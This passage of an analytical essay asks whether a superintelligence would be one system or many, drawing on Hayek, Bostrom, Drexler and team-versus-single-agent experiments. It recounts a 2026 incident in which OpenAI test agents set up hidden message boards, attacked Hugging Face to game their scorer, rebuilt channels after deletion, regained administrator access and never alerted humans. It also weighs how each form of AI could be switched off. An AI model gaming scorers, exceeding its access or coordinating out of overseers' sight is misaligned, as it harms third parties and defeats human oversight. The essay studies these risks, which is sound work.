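The economist Friedrich Hayek made a stronger case for intelligence on the spot in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which argued against central planning of an economy. He wrote that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and exists only in pieces held by different people. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling empty space on cargo ships. A planning office that receives statistics cannot use such knowledge, because the statistics leave out the details that matter. Hayek concluded that people who know the local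 circumstances should make the decisions, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy.

A bridge site is full of local knowledge. A foreman may know that one lorry driver always arrives late, or that the ground by the east pier gets soft after rain. A superintelligence could receive pictures from every robot and remember them all, so it could collect far more of this knowledge than any planning office of 1945, and it might well notice the driver's lateness before the foreman did.

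Hayek's argument still holds for knowledge that doesn't show up in pictures. Nobody knows how soft the ground is until something heavy stands on it, and the unwritten skills of chip-factory workers are hard to record for a similar reason. A remote planner could tell a robot to test the ground and report back, which would take a fraction of a second. This works less well for knowledge that people would rather not share.

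Another reply is that the centre could send each site a copy of itself, which would know everything the centre knew when it made the copy. This would answer Hayek, but only by accepting his point that somebody on the spot should decide. Each site would also need suitable computers, and the copies might diverge or stop obeying the centre, which matters more for premise 6. One copy, running on a computer in a site office, could direct 50 robots with almost no delay from distance, whereas premise 5 puts a human-level planner in each robot.

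The best reason to put planners in the robots themselves is that connections fail. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a version of its robot model that runs without a network, partly for places with a poor connection or none, and followed it with *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*. Driverless cars generally respond to a lost connection by pulling over or stopping safely, but a drone can't hover for long, and a robot repairing a flood barrier may not have time to wait for the connection to return.

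People could also cut connections on purpose. If a superintelligence wanted lasting control and its robots stopped whenever they lost contact, its opponents could defeat a large fleet by jamming radio signals and cutting cables. Advance orders would help until something happened that they did not cover. Premise 5 is therefore much more plausible for robots that face resistance than for robots building a bridge with everyone's permission.

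### What different tasks need

For most work, the choice is between three kinds of control. A reflex corrects a movement directly from a sensor reading. A skill is a learned routine, such as fitting a bolt, that adjusts to what the cameras show. A planner decides what to do next.

| Task | How long a decision can wait | What the robot or site needs |
|---|---|---|
| Staying upright, stopping a bolt from slipping | About 1 to 10 milliseconds | A reflex |
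| Fitting a bolt or stacking plates | Up to about a quarter of a second for new instructions | Reflexes and a skill |
| Driving a lorry in traffic | A fraction of a second to brake, longer for a blocked road | A driving skill and a narrow planner |
| Choosing which girder to lift next | Minutes or hours | No planner on the spot |
| Finding out why a pump has failed, with a good connection | Seconds or minutes | Skills, with a distant planner |
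| The same repair with no connection | As long as people or machines can do without the pump | A capable planner, if that is shorter than the outage |

The times in the table are approximate, and better skills would move some tasks up it. A robot that had learned to replace every common part of a pump might not need a planner even during an outage. It would still be unable to fix an unfamiliar fault, and self-sufficient AI would eventually encounter many of these.

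Even then, a repair crew of 10 robots might need a capable planner in only one of them. That robot could direct the other nine over short cables if someone were jamming the radio.

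## Whether many agents can be one system

A repair crew in which one robot plans for nine others has ten bodies but only one decision-maker. If all ten robots could plan, the crew would make its decisions in ten places. Under Premise 6, a population of such robots is not one centralised system. That is true by definition if the robots decide for themselves, but many planners can still work as one organisation, as the people who build a bridge do. Premise 6 therefore limits what a superintelligence could achieve only if many planners can't act together well enough.

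### Bostrom's three forms and the singleton

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes two forms of superintelligence besides the collective kind, which is made up of many lesser minds. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. If each had to design a bridge, the fast one might do an engineer's year of work in an hour, the collective might divide the job among a million engineers, and the smarter one might find a design that no number of human engineers would have thought of.

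Only the collective form of superintelligence needs many minds, and Bostrom thought that even a collective might become a single mind if its members were integrated closely enough. He also expected a superintelligence of any form to be able to create the other two forms in time. A very fast mind might prefer to run copies of itself in distant places, because at 10,000 times human speed, a message's 200-millisecond round trip to the far side of the Earth would seem to last more than half an hour.

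In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as the highest decision-making agency, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Robots that planned for themselves could therefore belong to a singleton, even though premise 6 would be true of them.

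Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no government. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures accepted the same values, he would count them as one agency. The EA Forum's entry on the term likewise requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". This standard seems too loose, because people who want the same thing can still get in each other's way. Two crane drivers who both want the bridge finished may reach for the same girder. Shared values remove one cause of conflict, but somebody or something still has to decide who does what.

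### Four tests of unity

The word "system" covers groups whose members are connected in quite different ways. Four tests help to distinguish these groups: whether the members share a goal, share a memory, obey a common command, and have a single point of failure.

| | Common goal | Shared memory | Common command | One point whose loss stops the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An army | Mostly | Partly, through records and reports | Yes | Usually not, because deputies replace dead commanders |
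| An ant colony | Mostly | Partly, through scent trails | No | In many species the queen, though workers carry on for some time without her |
| The Internet | No | Partly, since many machines can read what others store | No | No |
| A thousand copies of one model | Only if their instructions give them one | What they learned in training, and later experience only if they can exchange it | Only if someone or something provides it | Often the company or data centre that runs them |

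Ants can do coordinated physical work without a central command, since the queen lays eggs but gives no orders. Army ants even link their bodies into bridges across gaps. But they inherited the behaviour that produces these bridges, and no colony could build one to a new design on request. A superintelligence would need to be as flexible as a construction firm, and ants are weak evidence that it could achieve this without some form of command.

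The Internet is the least unified of the four and probably the hardest to switch off, so a system can be hard to stop without being unified. The thousand copies show that agents can have identical minds without sharing one mind. Two copies of a model start with the same knowledge, but if they can't communicate, neither learns what the other discovers.

### Expectations of one dominant system

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. One route he describes is a technological breakthrough that puts one agency far enough ahead to prevent others from catching up. In his 2014 book, he says this depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. A project that went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a few days could leave behind rivals that had started only months later. If the same step took many years, several projects might complete it at about the same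 time.

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that one AI could improve itself so quickly that it outstripped the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many projects that bought and copied one another's improvements, as firms do. Yudkowsky has since argued that the number of systems may not matter. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent, because they could reason about one another's code to learn which promises the others would keep.

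If he is right, people could not protect themselves by setting one superintelligence against another. But his argument holds only if agents can work out each other's intentions from their code. In today's models, intentions depend on billions of numbers that even the developers can't fully interpret. A superintelligence might be able to interpret them, but its rivals would also be superintelligent and might have reasons to mislead it.

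Karnofsky's Cold Takes post reaches a similar danger without superintelligence or a single mind. His several hundred million copies come from dividing the computing needed to train a human-level system by the computing needed to run one. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and running takes 10¹⁴ a second:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

The company that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. This estimate is only as reliable as its two assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and changing only that figure to hers would reduce the number to 32 million copies. He adds that using all her central assumptions would give more copies than his, presumably because they involve a later and much larger training run.

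Fewer copies would still be an enormous workforce, so the assumption that they coordinate matters more than their number. Karnofsky relies on that assumption again when he answers the objection that AIs run by many companies and governments would keep one another in check. He says little about how the AIs would coordinate, except to suggest in a footnote that they could open email accounts.

The largest unauthorised collaboration between agents documented in 2026 had about 1,200 members. The 300 million copies in Karnofsky's scenario would be 250,000 times as many. Far more than 1,200 agents must have been running in the world, but no one has studied coordination in a group close to the size Karnofsky describes.

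### Expectations of many agents

Heylighen calls his superintelligent network of people and computers the Global Brain, and expects it to work something like a nervous system for the planet. People would see and act for it and supply many of its values, so it would not need robots to act physically. By the four tests, though, the Global Brain is closer to the Internet than to an army. It would have a shared memory, but unless its members came to agree on what to do, nobody could expect it to respond to a request such as building a bridge.

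In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that AI could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do without a single mind emerging. It could develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task, with some of them developing new services. A customer could order a bridge design from one service, a safety check from another and a construction schedule from a third, and no service would have goals beyond its own task.

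This is a good argument that high ability doesn't require one agent with its own long-term goal. It is less convincing as a forecast, because customers also want agents that will take on a whole project, and companies had begun to sell them by 2026. Connecting Drexler's services to such an agent would put them all under one command.

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested in 2025 that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents that each lack general ability. By passing work to one another, the agents could do things that none of them could do alone. Tomašev and his colleagues worry that developers who test only single models might not notice, and they propose keeping such agents in controlled markets with auditing, reputations and human oversight.

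James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued more broadly in 2026 that intelligence has always been social. They say human intelligence grew through language and institutions, and that the next leap will look more like a city than like one giant brain. They also point to research suggesting that a single reasoning model works partly by simulating a debate between different voices. That research can support either side, because a model that simulates several voices still gives one answer and carries out one plan.

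The social view is probably right about where much of human ability comes from. But a society of agents could still have a ruler, just as cities have mayors and some have had dictators. All four proposals count against the idea of a single all-powerful program, but none rules out a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

### Comparing teams with single agents

Experiments can partly answer how well a system made of many agents would work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. In independent teams, agents worked alone, and a program joined their answers without checking them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that divided the work and reviewed the results. Decentralised teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct exchange between members. The researchers tested nine models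 on six sets of tasks and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

| Task | Single agent's score | Independent team | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

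The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the centralised team's 80.8% gain in finance means it scored 63.1%. Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can read regulatory filings while another searches the news. Making an object in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A centralised team gave the lookup to one agent, had another check supplies that all of them could already see, and left the only necessary step to a third.

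Every team did worse than a single agent on the Minecraft tasks and slightly worse at fixing software. Kim and colleagues explain that a single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory, while agents in a team must share what they have seen through messages, which lose some of it. They also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that a more capable central mind gains less from dividing its thinking.

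Part of this result might not apply to a superintelligence. The teams shared a fixed budget, so each member could take fewer steps, but a superintelligence with money could rent more computers. Its physical work would also divide more naturally than a Minecraft recipe, because two piers are in different places even if one mind plans both.

By one measure, independent teams multiplied errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The centralised figure was lower because a coordinator could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer. Both figures estimate the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not how much more often teams failed. A single agent already failed 43% of the Minecraft tasks, so no team could fail those more than about 2.3 times as often. When Kim and colleagues instead compared the share of tasks that teams and single agents failed, the ratio was only about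 1.1 to 1.3.

The study has other limits. It used models from 2025, and for two of its six sets of tasks it tested each arrangement on only 20 tasks. Its formula explained about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-back cases. The results are good evidence that no one form of organisation suits every task, but they don't show how thousands of agents would behave.

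*Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011) found that a group of agents can sometimes do as well without a central controller as with one. In its study of heating and cooling a building, each room's controller acted as a buyer in a small market, and the best market design matched a central controller that had information about the whole building. This supports Hayek's claim that prices can replace a planner, at least for a well-defined problem in which all the rooms need shares of the same resource. A market helps less when the agents first have to agree on what they are building.

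### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally provided a much larger test. To measure how well its models could break into software, it launched tens of thousands of agents that should have had no contact with one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared storage system, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found when OpenAI let them examine the records. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

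According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems, accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

Nobody gave the agents a joint goal. Each had its own task, and many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Agents with impossible tasks all wanted a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Their goals were therefore similar enough for them to work together, although each agent also wanted to pass its own task.

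The agents used a message board as shared memory. It held more than 1,000 messages within a few hours, and more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. One agent that was running out of budget passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, and the newer agent took over its work. The board also let the agents learn things that no single agent could have found out. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot observe the scorer running. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped, and other agents used it.

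The evidence that the agents acted under command is mixed. The agent that inherited the notes became a coordinator and sent others hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents picked at random had received work that traced back to it. But the investigators classified fewer than 4,000 messages as coordination and about 37,000 as sharing information or ideas. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, an AI analysis detected an assignment or a division of labour among the reasons for joining in only 25 cases.

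The agents also made rules for themselves, which were more than ants have but some way short of an army's chain of command. An agent could claim a job, veto a plan or ask others to hold off. When one asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The rules worked less well when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead.

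No single agent was essential. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified. Something outside the group had probably ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, partly because the attack had not produced what the agents were trying to get, but the remaining agents carried on. By the next day, some had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own storage system.

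The agents worked together, but they shared a mistaken belief. They had worked out the correct answers to their tasks within hours, but thought the scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not do this, so they could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to solve a problem that didn't exist. A coordinator can catch other agents' mistakes, as it did in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, but here the main coordinator shared the mistake.

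Wijk and colleagues had so many records that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. It made errors, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The cooperation may also depend on how these models were trained. OpenAI trains its models to work with one another through an official tool, and believes they extended this habit to improvised channels. A thousand agents with different training might have ignored one another or competed.

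### Why sub-agents diverge and copies may not

A sub-agent can diverge from the centre even if its goals stay the same, because it sees different things. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the agents' pictures of their environment overlapped by only 34% after 10 interactions. If the agents are building a bridge, a robot at the east pier may know that the ground is soft while the centre still relies on a survey that showed it was firm. The robot may then disobey an order because it shares the centre's goal of building the bridge.

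Goals can also change when the centre divides them up. If one planner has to finish its pier on time and another has to save steel, they will disagree about a delivery even though both are following orders. Sub-agents that learn from their own experience may differ more each week. The centre could send them all copies of its program, but this would erase some of the local knowledge that made them useful.

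A sub-agent also has to know which orders are genuine. On the OpenAI agents' message board, any agent could post under another's name, and at least one did so by accident. Several agents then started signing important messages with cryptographic keys. A signature shows that the same agent sent two messages, but not that its orders are sensible. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

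Exact copies are more likely to keep acting as one system. They start with the same dispositions, and each can predict what another would do by asking what it would do itself. In a 2010 paper about computer copies of human minds, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that copies who cared about a common project might accept their own deletion for its sake, and that groups of them could work together far more closely than people do. Many of the OpenAI agents did something similar when they ran experiments that might ruin their own chances to get information for the others.

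But identical minds can still have conflicting interests if their goals refer to themselves. Two copies that each want "my task" to succeed want different things. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment later abandoned its own version because it risked failing its task. Another agent tried to delay a test it had promised to run, and a third pressed it to keep its word. The second agent seems to have given in, partly because it believed it had already lost its chance of passing. Copies with a goal like finishing a bridge, which refers to no particular agent, would have less reason to argue.

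A drawback of similarity is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three independent inspectors are each right about a weld 80% of the time. A majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, because 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. Three identical copies that look at the same picture and reason in the same way are still right only 80% of the time. A superintelligence that wanted reliable sub-agents would have some reason to make them differ, although this would also make it harder for them to act as one system.

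It also matters whether any member of the group would warn people. Wijk and colleagues searched the records and found that between three and six of the 1,200 agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. If each agent had independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting the others, there would still have been about a 30% chance that nobody did. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks, and some agents said they knew of no easy way to tell anyone. Copies of one model aren't independent, however. If one would report a plan, many others in the same position probably would too, and if one would not, recruiting another thousand adds little risk of being reported.

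### Switching off each form

| Form | What people would have to stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One program in one data centre | That data centre | Noticing in time, and finding any hidden copies |
| One planner with many simple robots | The planner or its connections | Robots may fail dangerously when they lose contact |
| Robots that plan for themselves | Each robot, or the power and parts they all need | Losing the centre doesn't stop them |
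| Many copies run by one company | All the company's copies, and any memory they share | Finding every copy and everything they left behind |
| Copies run by many companies | Enough of them to end the harmful activity | No one person has the authority |
| A network of services or a Global Brain | Particular services or links | People depend on them, and may themselves be parts of the system |

People can act against a centralised system in one place, so a hostile system has a reason to spread out. Karnofsky expects AIs to acquire property, for example, which could be spread over several sites. Moving there would make the AIs more distributed without changing their goals. But each site would need power, chips and people or machines to maintain it.

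A network of limited services is easier to stop one piece at a time, as long as the pieces share no aim. If one bridge-design service gives dangerous advice, customers can use another. But if the services depend on one another, switching off one may stop many others that people want to keep. The Global Brain has no ordinary off switch, but its human members could refuse to carry out its recommendations.

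Stopping the OpenAI agents was slow, even though this was an easy case because one company owned the computers, the models and the message board. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an earlier group of agents that was using the storage system as a message board, but the staff on call decided to let the run continue. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the storage system and erased the messages, but agents had a new board within two days.

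OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and blocked the test that day. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the research model's family, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of that model. On 29 July, staff found one more version still running with little traffic. According to OpenAI, this last part of the response took nine days, even though the agents had no known copies outside the company.

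The agents' shared memory also outlasted many of them. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that the earlier ones had left in the storage system and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping every copy of the original model would not have prevented this, because the new agents needed only the stored material.
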